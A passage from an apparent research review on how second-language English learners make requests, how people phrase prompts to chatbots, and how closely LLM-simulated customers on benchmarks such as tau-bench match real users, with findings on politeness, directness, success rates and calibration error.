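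In Rose's data from Hong Kong, the weakest pupils could not transfer their indirect Cantonese habits, which fits Takahashi and Beebe's argument. The strongest pupils asked indirectly in English, but they might have either transferred a Cantonese habit or learned an English one, since both languages favour indirect requests in these situations. Telling these explanations apart would require a situation in which the two languages differ.

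In 1996, Satomi Takahashi studied which request forms Japanese learners of English are willing to transfer from their first language. She had learners judge how well several indirect Japanese requests suited a situation and how closely English sentences matched those requests. They often treated "Would you please...?" as equivalent to very polite Japanese forms that are closer in effect to "I was wondering if you could...". Their judgements also depended on the size of the favour, while proficiency made little difference. Transfer thus depends partly on what learners believe the two languages have in common, so a list of grammatical differences between Japanese and English would not predict it.

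### Why "more indirect" is the wrong description

Second-language speakers are not necessarily more indirect than native speakers, even if they come from a country with a reputation for reserve, such as Japan. Rinnert and Kobayashi (1999) studied hints in Japanese and English because Japanese speakers hint fairly often in real requests, yet rate hints as less polite than one would expect. That pattern alone does not show that a simulated Japanese customer should hint in English too.

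Most of the evidence on Japanese learners suggests the opposite. Economidou-Kogetsidis and Halenko review several studies that found them too direct for English. In one of these, by Timpe-Laughlin and Dombi (2020), Japanese learners at B1 level made 80% of their requests directly and added no supporting moves. They were talking to an automated system, which may have affected how they spoke. Another study found that 48 Japanese learners at the same level were significantly more direct than native speakers and relied mainly on commands with "please".

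Limited grammar is one explanation, since "I want a refund" is far easier to produce than "I was wondering whether a refund would be possible". Some learners also choose to be direct. Biesenbach-Lucas describes a Taiwanese graduate student who thought her emails had to "sound important and urgent" to get her professor's attention, and didn't realise that they might seem coercive. Other learners may sensibly prefer a plain request when they aren't sure of the alternatives, because it is less likely to be misunderstood.

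In other cases, learners are more indirect than native speakers. The German students in Canada, for example, often asked "would you mind" questions. Greek-speaking Cypriots seem to be more direct on some occasions than on others. Karpava (2025), in *The Effect of L1 Linguistic and Cultural Background on L2 Pragmatic Competence*, tested 80 first-year students and found that they mainly used conventionally indirect requests, whereas Economidou-Kogetsidis found that students from the same country were markedly direct in real emails.

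It is safer for a simulator to treat the core request, its softening and the supporting moves as separate features. A learner can make the core request more directly than a native speaker but use more words in the supporting moves, as the exchange students in Britain often did. With a single instruction to "be indirect", the simulator would get at least one of these features wrong.

### Invented situations and real messages

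Method may explain the contradictory findings from Cyprus as much as the students do. Much of the older research relies on written scenario questionnaires, which linguists call discourse completion tasks. Each item describes a situation, such as needing to borrow a classmate's notes, and leaves a blank in a short dialogue for the participant to fill in. Researchers can give the same situations to hundreds of people in several languages and vary one thing at a time, such as whether the other person is a friend or a professor.

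The answers show what people think they would say. Nobody will refuse the request or take offence, so participants have less reason to be careful. The format also affects which strategies appear. According to Biesenbach-Lucas, hints are rare in these studies, presumably because the instructions tell participants to write a request. Karpava's results support this explanation. Her students sometimes avoided making a request in a role play, but in the written questionnaire they all made one in every situation.

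Researchers can't apply one correction for the bias, because it doesn't always run in the same direction. Comparisons that Eskin reviews suggest that people make more conventionally indirect requests and give more reasons in real life than on questionnaires. But in the emails Biesenbach-Lucas studied, direct requests and hints were both more common than they usually are in questionnaire studies. Real conversations and emails to a professor are different settings, and neither may be a good guide to what people type in a chat window.

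Role plays are somewhat more realistic because participants respond to another person, but the request is still invented. Karpava gave the same students a questionnaire, a multiple-choice test and a role play, and found no clear overall difference between the tasks. This gives some support for comparing results across these methods, but all three use made-up situations, so it doesn't show that any of them matches real behaviour.

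Real messages have problems too. Biesenbach-Lucas's students all wrote to the same professor. They were also all taking graduate courses in how to teach English to speakers of other languages, so they had probably thought about English more than most learners do. The study of Cypriot emails that recorded "Mr Paul" could only estimate the students' level from their writing and the university's entry requirements. Researchers also can't be sure what an ambiguous message was meant to achieve. Miura left hints out of her analysis because she couldn't ask the speakers what they had intended.

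The same data can give different results depending on how the researcher classifies common phrases. The original scheme counts "I want" as direct. Several researchers, including Rinnert and Kobayashi, count it as indirect and treat "I need" as a hint. When Biesenbach-Lucas applied both schemes to student emails, requests for appointments and comments were mostly direct under the original scheme and mostly indirect under the other.

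In the shop role plays, counting "I want" and "I would like" as indirect would lower the share of direct requests from 66% to about 37% at A1, from 56% to 20% at A2 and from 44% to 11% at B1. Learners at higher levels would still be less direct. A developer who wants a simulator to match a published rate of directness therefore needs the researcher's definitions as well as the number, and would do better to match particular phrases.

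The largest gap in the evidence is how often learners hint. Questionnaires discourage hints, Miura excluded them, and the American emails suggest that Asian graduate students hint less than native speakers when they ask one professor for more time. These sources don't give a usable estimate of how often an A2 speaker of English would hint when seeking a refund.

### Should native speakers be the standard?

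Nearly all these studies describe learners by how far they differ from native speakers. The words "failure", "overuse" and "too direct" imply that the native speaker's way of asking is correct. Barron notes that linguists have debated since the mid-1990s whether native speakers are an appropriate standard.

One objection is that native speakers don't share a single norm. An Australian and an American may ask for the same thing differently, and so may two Americans. A person's own norms can also change. Barron cites research on American families who had moved to Israel, which suggests that a second language can change how people speak their first. Another objection is that much of the world's English is used between people who all learned it later in life. When a Korean engineer writes to a Brazilian supplier, it is not obvious why either should sound like a native speaker. Learners may also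 know the native norm and prefer not to follow it.

If a lecturer finds an email rude and refuses the request, the student is worse off, whatever one thinks of the norm. This practical concern could be used to defend the comparison with native speakers, but it supports studying the people who read the messages, who may not be native speakers. *Email requests* (Winans, 2020) examined how grammatical softeners affect perceived politeness, using judgements from instructors with diverse language backgrounds.

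How closely a simulated learner matches real learners of the same background and level matters much more than how far it differs from native speakers. Comparing it with native speakers can reveal that it has slipped into fluent English, but can't show that it has the right habits. A simulated Greek student who hints constantly and a real one who writes "Mr Paul, I want my grade" both differ from native speakers, but in different ways.

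## Do people ask a machine the way they ask a person?

Most research on second-language requests covers messages to people who can take offence or refuse, such as professors. An AI assistant has no rank, and few users expect it to feel imposed on, so learners may not phrase requests to it the way they do to people.

### Two years of ChatGPT prompts

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all taken from conversations that users made public through ChatGPT's share function. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. In both years, users asked for something in about 98% of prompts, and most of the rest were greetings, thanks and goodbyes.

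About a third of the requests were questions seeking information, such as "Who wrote this song?" The rest asked ChatGPT to do a task. The table gives each form's share of these task requests, calculated from the study's counts (661 requests in 2023 and 675 in 2025).

| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Translate the song. | 49.3% | 39.3% |
| Statement | I need this song translated. | 26.0% | 28.9% |
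| Question asking for the task | Can you translate this song? | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Fragment | translate song | 6.4% | 13.2% |
| Pasted text with no instruction | (the lyrics alone) | 5.7% | 11.1% |

Šekrst and Karlić call commands and information questions direct and the other four forms indirect. By that definition, indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7% of all requests, mostly because fragments and pasted text both roughly doubled. But much learner research uses a scheme that would count "I want" statements and most fragments as direct. The typical indirect request in that scheme, the "can you" question, became less common. Over the same period, the share of requests with a politeness marker such as "please", "thank you" or "hello" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

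The largest change was in the share of task requests that named the action the user wanted, which fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. "Translate the text below" names the action, but when a user writes "Here's the song", ChatGPT has to infer that they want a translation. Part of the drop came from the later sample having more follow-up messages, such as "Continue" and "Try again", which depend on what came before. Among opening messages alone, the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

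Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now rely on the system to infer what they want. They reject politeness as an explanation because a chatbot has no feelings to protect. Their account is plausible, but the data can't establish it. ChatGPT gained many users between the two samples, so, as they acknowledge, the 2025 prompts may simply come from different people. The writers' first languages are also unknown. If the later sample contains more second-language speakers, some of the extra fragments may come from people who found a full sentence hard to write. Shared conversations also aren't typical. People may prefer to share exchanges that went well or were funny, and a learner may not want to publish a message full of mistakes.

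Customer-service data allow a more direct comparison between messages to people and messages to machines. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a language model rate customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but there was no significant difference in clarity or in how much useful information they contained. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) likewise classed only 4.71% of people's messages to an assistant as polite and nearly all the rest as neutral. Zhang and Yu do not report the customers' first languages, so it is unclear whether their result holds for learners.

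### A fragment is not a hint

"To English" and "Here's the song" both count as indirect in Šekrst and Karlić's scheme. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, put such messages in separate categories. They analysed chats in which 30 native English speakers followed a recipe with help from a cooking assistant that a person secretly operated. They coded "Next step" as a request without a full sentence and "I'm ready to start" as a hint. Sixteen participants belonged to a group the researchers call hyper-efficient, who often typed fragments and rarely softened them. The most polite participant avoided fragments and moved through the recipe with hints such as "I'm ready for the next step".

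An assistant that can change orders can mishandle terse commands and hints in different ways. If a customer types "refund jacket", the action is clear, and the assistant only has to find out which jacket and where to send the money. If she writes "The jacket is a little tight on me", the sentence is complete, but she may want a refund, a larger size, advice on stretching leather or nothing at all. The assistant has to work out whether she is asking for anything, and then what. It can fail by offering sympathy and doing nothing, or by starting a return she didn't want. Fragments without a verb fall in between. "To English" is clear after a request to translate something into French, but much less clear as an opening message.

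A fluent customer and an A2 speaker can also type the same fragment, such as "refund jacket", and only their next message will tell them apart. If the assistant asks a question, the fluent customer can explain at length, whereas the A2 speaker may already have typed everything she could. A simulator that opens with a fragment and then answers follow-up questions in polished paragraphs would resemble the A2 speaker only in its first message.

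### Learners talking to machines

The closest evidence on how learners make requests to machines comes mainly from speech. In *Exploring L2 learners' request behavior in a multi-turn conversation*, Timpe-Laughlin and Dombi (2020) recorded 107 learners of English making two requests to an automated agent. Most requests were direct, and the learners mainly used "want" statements and "can you" questions. They softened the core request more often than they added reasons or other supporting moves, whereas most research on learners has found the reverse. Hungarian and Japanese speakers made their requests differently. First-language habits could explain this, but the groups may also have differed in schooling or proficiency.

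In *L2 learners' pragmatic output* (2023), Timpe-Laughlin, Dombi and colleagues had 47 learners make requests to a boss, played once by an AI agent and once by a person. The conversations with the AI agent were more businesslike, and the learners used more supporting moves, and a wider variety of them, with the person. *Human Versus Machine* (2022) describes the same design with 47 learners and probably draws on the same recordings. It reports that the number and types of requests were similar in both versions.

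These results suggest that learners keep the core request and cut the material around it. They may cut more in ordinary use, because in the role play they were told to treat even the machine as a boss. Someone who knows they are typing to a shop's chatbot has no such reason to be deferential.

Learners also simplify for different reasons than native speakers do. Wu, Rough and colleagues (2020, *See what I'm saying?*) asked 16 native English speakers and 16 Mandarin speakers to do everyday tasks with Google Assistant, such as setting an alarm. The tasks were shown as pictures so that participants couldn't copy wording from the instructions. Native speakers kept their commands short because they doubted the system, while the Mandarin speakers worked around gaps in their own English. One who didn't know the word "volume" asked for "voice" or "sound" instead. Another needed more time to think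 than the assistant allowed, and lost commands when it reset. Typing removes that time pressure, and a current assistant could probably guess what "voice" meant, but learners would still have to work around words they don't know.

Oeschger (2024), in *Chatbots in the English Classroom*, suggests that learners may write more accurately when they chat with a dialogue system than with a classmate, although they get fewer chances to use complex or socially appropriate language. Zhang and Yu's customers, however, used less accurate grammar with a machine than with a person. The setting may explain the difference, since a classroom exercise is very unlike a complaint about a parcel. According to *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, learners also copied sentence structures more from an AI partner than from a human one, so their later requests in a conversation may partly reflect the assistant's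 English.

Some people are polite to a chatbot even though they know it serves no practical purpose. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, including 15 who had learned English as a foreign language. One of the 15 thanks the chatbot and says "please", but is sometimes rude when it misunderstands. Twelve of the 15 described treating the system like a person at times, compared with 13 of the 21 native speakers. This is consistent with learners keeping their social habits, but the groups are small and the students described their own behaviour from memory.

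### Changing the language instead of the wording

A second-language speaker who struggles with an English request can also stop writing in English. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% of chatbot users said they wrote in Italian and 52% also used English. Many chose English for work and Italian for personal matters, and some thought English produced more reliable answers. A small group used Italian almost exclusively because they didn't know another language well enough, so a test of English-speaking learners would never include them.

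Where assistants handle the local language badly, people may do the opposite. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Of the students, 73.8% spoke mainly the Creole with their families, but 66.7% preferred English with AI. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and culture. They used mostly English in both. The Creole and Spanish together rose from 15% of messages in the first conversation to 24% in the second, though that difference could be due to chance. Students changed language between messages and mixed languages within a message only about 2 to 3% of the time. The chatbot always opened in English, which may have encouraged students to stay in English.

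Usage logs show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined 686,722 conversations between 54,841 people and Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who knew it. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. Languages in which models scored poorly on a standard test hardly appeared in the conversations. Early adopters may have known more English than their neighbours, and models have improved since, so some of these users may now have gone back to their first language.

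Logs are less useful for finding out who uses a translator. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 5 to 6% of the non-English prompts in two large public collections were requests for the assistant itself to translate something. But someone who writes in Korean, runs the text through a translator and pastes the result into a chat leaves only a fluent English message, which looks as if a native speaker wrote it. Interviews can reveal this practice. A Burmese student told Viana and colleagues that people could write in their own style and have ChatGPT convert it for a global audience. Public logs also overrepresent English. In *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), English accounted for 76.3% of 600 sampled conversations but an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

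Users who change language may still get a reply they cannot read. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two small models conversations in which an invented bilingual user ended with a question that mixed two languages. The models usually answered in the main language of that question, even when earlier messages showed that the user had trouble with that language. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose suitable replies for users with limited skills in their second language, 81.4% of their choices were mainly in the user's first language.

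### What each outcome would mean for a simulator

Learners probably phrase the core request to a machine somewhat as they would to a person, but they apologize and explain less. Which language they use depends on the task and on what they expect the assistant to handle. The best studies comparing how the same learners address a person and a machine used spoken role plays, so we can only guess how far this holds for typed requests to a current assistant.

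If people keep their request habits when they talk to a machine, developers can use much of the linguistic research directly. A simulated A2 speaker would say "I want" more often than a B1 speaker, and Hungarian and Japanese customers would need separate profiles. Developers should still reduce supporting moves, such as explanations, in any profile based on emails to professors, because otherwise the simulator would give explanations that real customers leave out.

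If most people instead type "refund jacket", whatever their first language, learners and native speakers would start their conversations in much the same way. The simulator would then need to reproduce the problems that come later, when a learner lacks a word, misreads a question or can't rephrase an answer. Research on vocabulary and reading would be a better basis for simulating these problems than research on politeness.

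An English-speaking simulator doesn't represent customers who write to the assistant in their first language. Those who still write in English are a selected group, who may do so because the assistant handles their own language badly or the company supports only English. Linguistic research has little on such people and far more on Japanese and German speakers, who probably have less need to write to an assistant in English. Some customers will alternate between languages. *When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) includes instructions for simulating a B2 Korean student who mixes Korean and English while practising speech with a tutor. A simulator with those instructions might mix languages within a message far more often than the students in Curaçao and Aruba did when typing.

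Customers who use a translator need to be simulated differently. The simulator would have to write the request in Korean, pass it through a translation system and read the assistant's reply in translation. Its English would be fluent, and the errors would come from words whose meaning changed when the request or reply was translated. A simulator that imitates second-language speakers by dropping articles would miss these errors.

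## Do simulated users behave like real ones, and for whom?

A simulator that doesn't behave like fluent English speakers is unlikely to behave like second-language speakers without further work. Two studies tested how closely simulators match people on τ-bench. In each study, people and simulators played the customer with the same assistant and the same tasks.

### 451 Americans play the customer

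Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read the customer's instructions beside a chat window, typed messages to the assistant and then filled in a survey. Each of the 165 tasks was done three times, which gave 495 conversations. The assistant was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer.

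They summarise the comparison in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six parts. Four parts describe behaviour, such as how often a user is polite or expresses frustration. For each feature, they compute

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, so its similarity on short turns is about 7. The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely a model's survey answers match those of the people who had the conversation.

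The table compares three sets of scores. The first measures how similar separate batches of people were to one another, which is a realistic upper limit. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31 models.

| Part of the index | People and other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best score by any simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (politeness, length) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Information (how much, how early) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
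| Clarification (hedging, questions, pushback) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors (frustration, blame, new plans) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Success rates | about 92 | about 88 | about 92 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Overall | about 93 | 76 | 76 |

A simulator can produce roughly the right success rate while writing quite unlike a person. The simulators were closest to people in success rates, where the best ones differed from people about as much as one batch of people differed from another. They were furthest from people in communication style, which includes much of what linguists study in learners.

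In an airline task, a real user and a simulated one responded differently when the assistant brought up the wrong booking. The person typed "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking it needed and told the assistant to add three bags to the one it had found. But not all simulators expressed more uncertainty than people. GPT-4o did so in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM, a model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0%.

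The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer what the assistant needs and go along with its mistakes. This is plausible, but the study didn't test separately how each behaviour affected the success rate. A low success rate doesn't show that simulated users are realistic either. The assistant did worse with the four models trained specially for simulation than with people, and the researchers think this was because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

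Models also gave higher ratings than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the participants' conversations with the assistant and asked it to complete the same survey. Its ratings were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the assistant had completed the task.

Of the participants in this study, 89% said English was their primary language. The remaining 11%, or about 50 people, may include second-language speakers, but the study doesn't report their results separately. It also kept only conversations that another model, GPT-5, judged to be good role-playing, based partly on whether the participant had followed the instructions. In a check of 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a person considered acceptable. A learner who misread the English instructions could easily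 look like a careless participant, so such a filter might remove some of the misunderstandings a study of learners would need to keep.

Playing a customer is also different from being one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated shoppers with real purchase records, points out that a simulated user on τ-bench cannot decide against its assigned goal. It also notes that Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulators with role-players, not real customers. A paid participant has a reason to finish a return that a tired customer might abandon. If learners give up more often than other customers, testing with paid role-players would underestimate how badly the assistant serves them.

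### What a similarity score can miss

The index compares averages, so it may not detect individual simulated users who behave wrongly. To test this, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed real sessions with a simulator, then replayed them again with one of ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing a different goal. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set gave the faulty replays reliably lower scores.

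Measures adapted from the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. The undetected faults included a simulated user who changed language after the first message and one whose writing style was replaced with a contrasting one. Both would be serious errors in a simulated learner. The measures were designed for τ-bench's customer service tasks and might do better on those than on these sessions, which didn't involve customer service. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed the faults.

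Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study to test whether simulators that sound human also lead the assistant to succeed and fail where it does with real users. They found that sounding human did not ensure this, and that ranking simulation methods by how human they seemed gave a different order from ranking them by how well they reproduced the assistant's results. A developer who picks the most natural-sounding simulated learner may therefore misjudge the assistant.

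### Speakers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues did the other τ-bench study, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and GPT-4o as the assistant. To select the tasks, they had GPT-4o also play the customer, five times in each of the 115 retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how many times the assistant succeeded, from zero to five, and took three from each level, for 18 in total. They removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions. Each participant did four tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones.

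The American participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. Most groups had about 40 people. The table includes only participants aged 18 to 34, the age range of everyone in the other three countries. The two error columns show the share of conversations in which the assistant took the right action with wrong details, such as a return to the wrong payment method, and the share in which it left out or misstated information the customer had asked for.

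| Who played the customer | Success rate | Calibration error | Wrong details | Wrong or missing information | Polite turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | n/a | 32.2% | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | 27.9% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 | 36.8% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | 33.3% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | 38.5% | 23.6% | 21.4% |
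| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | 33.8% | 21.7% | 18.7% |

The calibration error is again the average size of the gap, across difficulty levels, between the assistant's success rates with people and with the simulator. Overall success rates can hide these gaps, as two levels from the American results show. On the hardest tasks, the assistant succeeded 0% of the time with the simulator and 30.8% with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, so if the two levels count equally, the calibration error is 25.9 points. The average success rates are much closer, at 30% with the simulator and 34.9% with people, because the gaps run in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

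Americans of all ages had a calibration error of 15.1 across all six levels, although their overall success rate of 45.2% was less than five points below the simulator's. Some error is unavoidable with this method, because people can only do better than the simulator on tasks where it always failed and can only do worse on tasks where it always succeeded.

On the hardest tasks, the assistant sometimes succeeded with people even though it had never succeeded with the simulator, which suggests that simulated customers are not always easier to help than real ones. The simulated success rate also depends on which model plays the customer, so there is no single rate to correct. When Seshadri and colleagues tried four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That range is about as large as the gap between the two groups of young Americans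 in the table.

#### What the country results show

The assistant's success rates did not differ significantly between countries, which is mildly reassuring, but the study could have missed a difference large enough to matter to a company. With 40 people doing four tasks each, a group has about 160 conversations, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 11 percentage points either way. Accounting for each person contributing several conversations would probably widen it.

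The simulator matched young speakers of Standard American English best, with a calibration error of 13.0, compared with 15.6 for Kenyans. The significance tests covered success, not calibration error, so it is unclear how much of this difference is due to chance.

All participants also considered themselves proficient in English, and the results are not broken down by first language or tested proficiency. The participants could deal with a shop in English for more than half an hour, so we can't tell from the results what would happen to an A2 speaker.

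The clearest disparity was within the United States. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a significant difference. Among people over 55, the gap was almost 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. Most of these participants probably grew up speaking English, so a simulator can represent people badly even when they are writing in their first language.

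The two American groups wrote messages of similar length and politeness. Their turns averaged 12.6 and 12.4 words, and 19.1% and 19.7% of them were polite, so neither message length nor politeness explains the difference in success. A simulator adjusted to match these figures would look right for both groups but could still miss that difference. The same could happen with learners.

#### Who caused the failures

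The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated user | Real user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| User | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Real users caused more of the failures by being ambiguous, misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the task required. These figures are the basis for Seshadri and colleagues' warning that simulation can obscure failures that begin with a user's misunderstanding. A clearer question from the assistant might have prevented some of the misunderstandings, so blaming the user can be misleading.

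### Conversations people started themselves

The participants in both τ-bench studies were following instructions. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, instead used about 1,000 English conversations that people had started with chatbots for their own reasons. The conversations cover 16 subject areas, including health, job applications and travel. The researchers summarised each user's task in a sentence and had seven simulators attempt the same task with an assistant. They then compared the real and simulated conversations using a method they call realsim.

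Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also praised the assistant more, revealed more about themselves and tended to make fewer grammar and spelling mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude that these simulators leave out much of the friction in real conversations, such as missing context, errors and dissatisfaction, so tests that use them may give overly optimistic results. The researchers did not measure how often the assistant succeeded, so the effect on test results is an inference.

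Some simulators received only the description "a human user", while others received a persona suited to the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. All three models disclosed personal information less realistically with the detailed persona. GPT-5.2's score rose from 58.0 to 91.5 on a scale where 0 means that simulated and real users disclosed the same kinds of personal information equally often. A simulator told to play a Korean learner of English might likewise keep mentioning Korea or its difficulties with English, when a real customer would just ask about the parcel.

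Error counts can be misleading too. With the general description, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 9.91, close to the real users' 9.17, but it wrote more than four times as many words. A grammar checker also can't distinguish the mistakes of a hurried native speaker from those of a learner or a model imitating casual writing. The real users' first languages are unknown, so their writing can't serve as a standard for learners.

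The seventh simulator, UserLM, came closest to real users on most of the measures. It was trained on data from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations, which probably helped. But on τ-bench it scored only about 62 on the User-Sim Index, well below the best prompted models. This may be because Liu and colleagues' test gave it only a one-sentence aim to follow, whereas a simulated τ-bench customer has to keep track of order details, conditions and second choices. It could be similarly hard to build a simulated learner that writes realistic messages and also handles the task accurately.

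### When simulators came close to human ratings

The best evidence for simulators comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants worked with nine assistants, either on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or blog post. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average.

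The researchers then tried to reproduce the ratings without people. GPT-4o extracted a profile from each human conversation, recording which maths concepts the person understood or, for documents, their preferences. The profile could also describe their writing and how they interacted, such as whether they gave short answers or asked for clarification. GPT-4o then played that person in a new conversation with the assistant, and a separate instance rated the assistant.

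To compare the ratings, Dou and colleagues divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the groups in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| | Simulator without a profile | Simulator with the best profile | Model rating the human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
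| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Document creation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The last column provides a baseline for judging the simulators, because even when the rating model read the real conversations, it did not order the groups exactly as people did. In maths tutoring, replacing the people with profiled simulators lowered the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.77. A simulated maths conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues later found that SimulatorArena's simulator ranked assistants better than the five other simulators they tested, so its success isn't limited to the original data.

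This result is compatible with the inflated ratings in the τ-bench study, since overrating every assistant by the same amount doesn't change their order.

Each profile came from the conversation that the simulator was trying to reproduce, so it already contained information about how that person had behaved and what they had understood. The study therefore shows that a simulator can partly reconstruct known users, but not that it can predict how people it has no record of will fare with an assistant. In document creation, participants rated most assistants about the same, apart from two weak models. Part of the correlation there may come from telling those two apart from the rest, which is easier than distinguishing between good assistants.

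#### Which parts of the profile helped

In maths tutoring, the best profile described only how the user interacts. Writing style alone made little difference in either task, and Dou and colleagues suggest that current models cope well with superficial differences in wording. If that also holds for second-language speakers, missing articles and wrong verb endings would matter less than giving short answers, not asking questions and being reluctant to correct the assistant.

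The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the simulators often didn't write in the style they were given. In document creation, grammar errors and sentence fragments were among the features they most often left out. An experiment can't show that grammar errors are harmless if the simulated users rarely make them. Adding more information to a profile also made the simulators worse at following its instructions on how to interact. This is a problem for simulating learners, because a developer would want to specify at least their first language, reading level, writing level and way of making requests.

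The human data support profiling individuals. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 12 of these pairs (35.3%), one reached the right answer and the other didn't. Two A2 speakers might well differ as much, and a single simulated "A2 customer" would then represent neither.

### What this means for second-language learners

None of these studies recruited second-language learners as a group or measured anyone's English proficiency, so they can't be used to estimate the gap between simulators and learners. They still show that developers shouldn't assume the gap is small, because unmodified simulators write noticeably differently from fluent English speakers, who should be the easiest to imitate.

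Simulators may resemble second-language speakers more than native speakers in some ways, such as politeness. They say "please" and "thank you" far more than the American participants did. In the emails to an American professor discussed earlier, second-language students also used more softening words than native speakers in some requests, especially "please". An overly polite simulator could therefore happen to match some learners' politeness better than native speakers'. It would still differ from an A2 speaker who can't explain what is wrong with a product or doesn't understand a refund policy.

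The direction of the error in success rates is just as uncertain. Simulated customers who understand everything probably make the assistant look better than it would with learners, and the high success rates in the larger τ-bench study are consistent with this. But in the four-country study, people sometimes succeeded where the simulator never did, so a company can't estimate the success rate for learners by subtracting a fixed number of points from its simulated rate.

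A company with many customers in Nairobi who are proficient in English could find the country results somewhat reassuring if it uses a similar assistant for similar tasks. It has no such evidence for customers who read English slowly or lack the words to correct a mistake.

SimulatorArena is more hopeful, because it shows that information from real users can make a simulator more useful for comparing assistants. To apply the method to A2 customers, a developer would first have to record some of them using an assistant, build simulator profiles from those conversations, and then check the simulators against other A2 customers. One study of learners could then help test many later versions of an assistant, but the developer would still have to recruit learners for that study.

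## Can a model be made to act like a second-language speaker?

To play an A2 customer from Korea convincingly, a model would have to make the kinds of mistakes she makes, ask for things the way she does and misunderstand the same replies. A simulator can do one of these without the others. Most of the research is about mistakes, which are the easiest to count.

### Adding a first language to the prompt

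Gao and colleagues had five language models play learners of English in an interview and compared the results with ICNALE, a collection of transcribed speech from Asian learners of English. The learners' first languages were Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Urdu.

Each model played the learners twice. The first time, the prompt contained no useful information about the learner's first language. The second time, the prompt described features of that language and gave example conversations of at least 20 turns, with English translations. The Thai material, for instance, explained which polite particles speakers add in formal settings.

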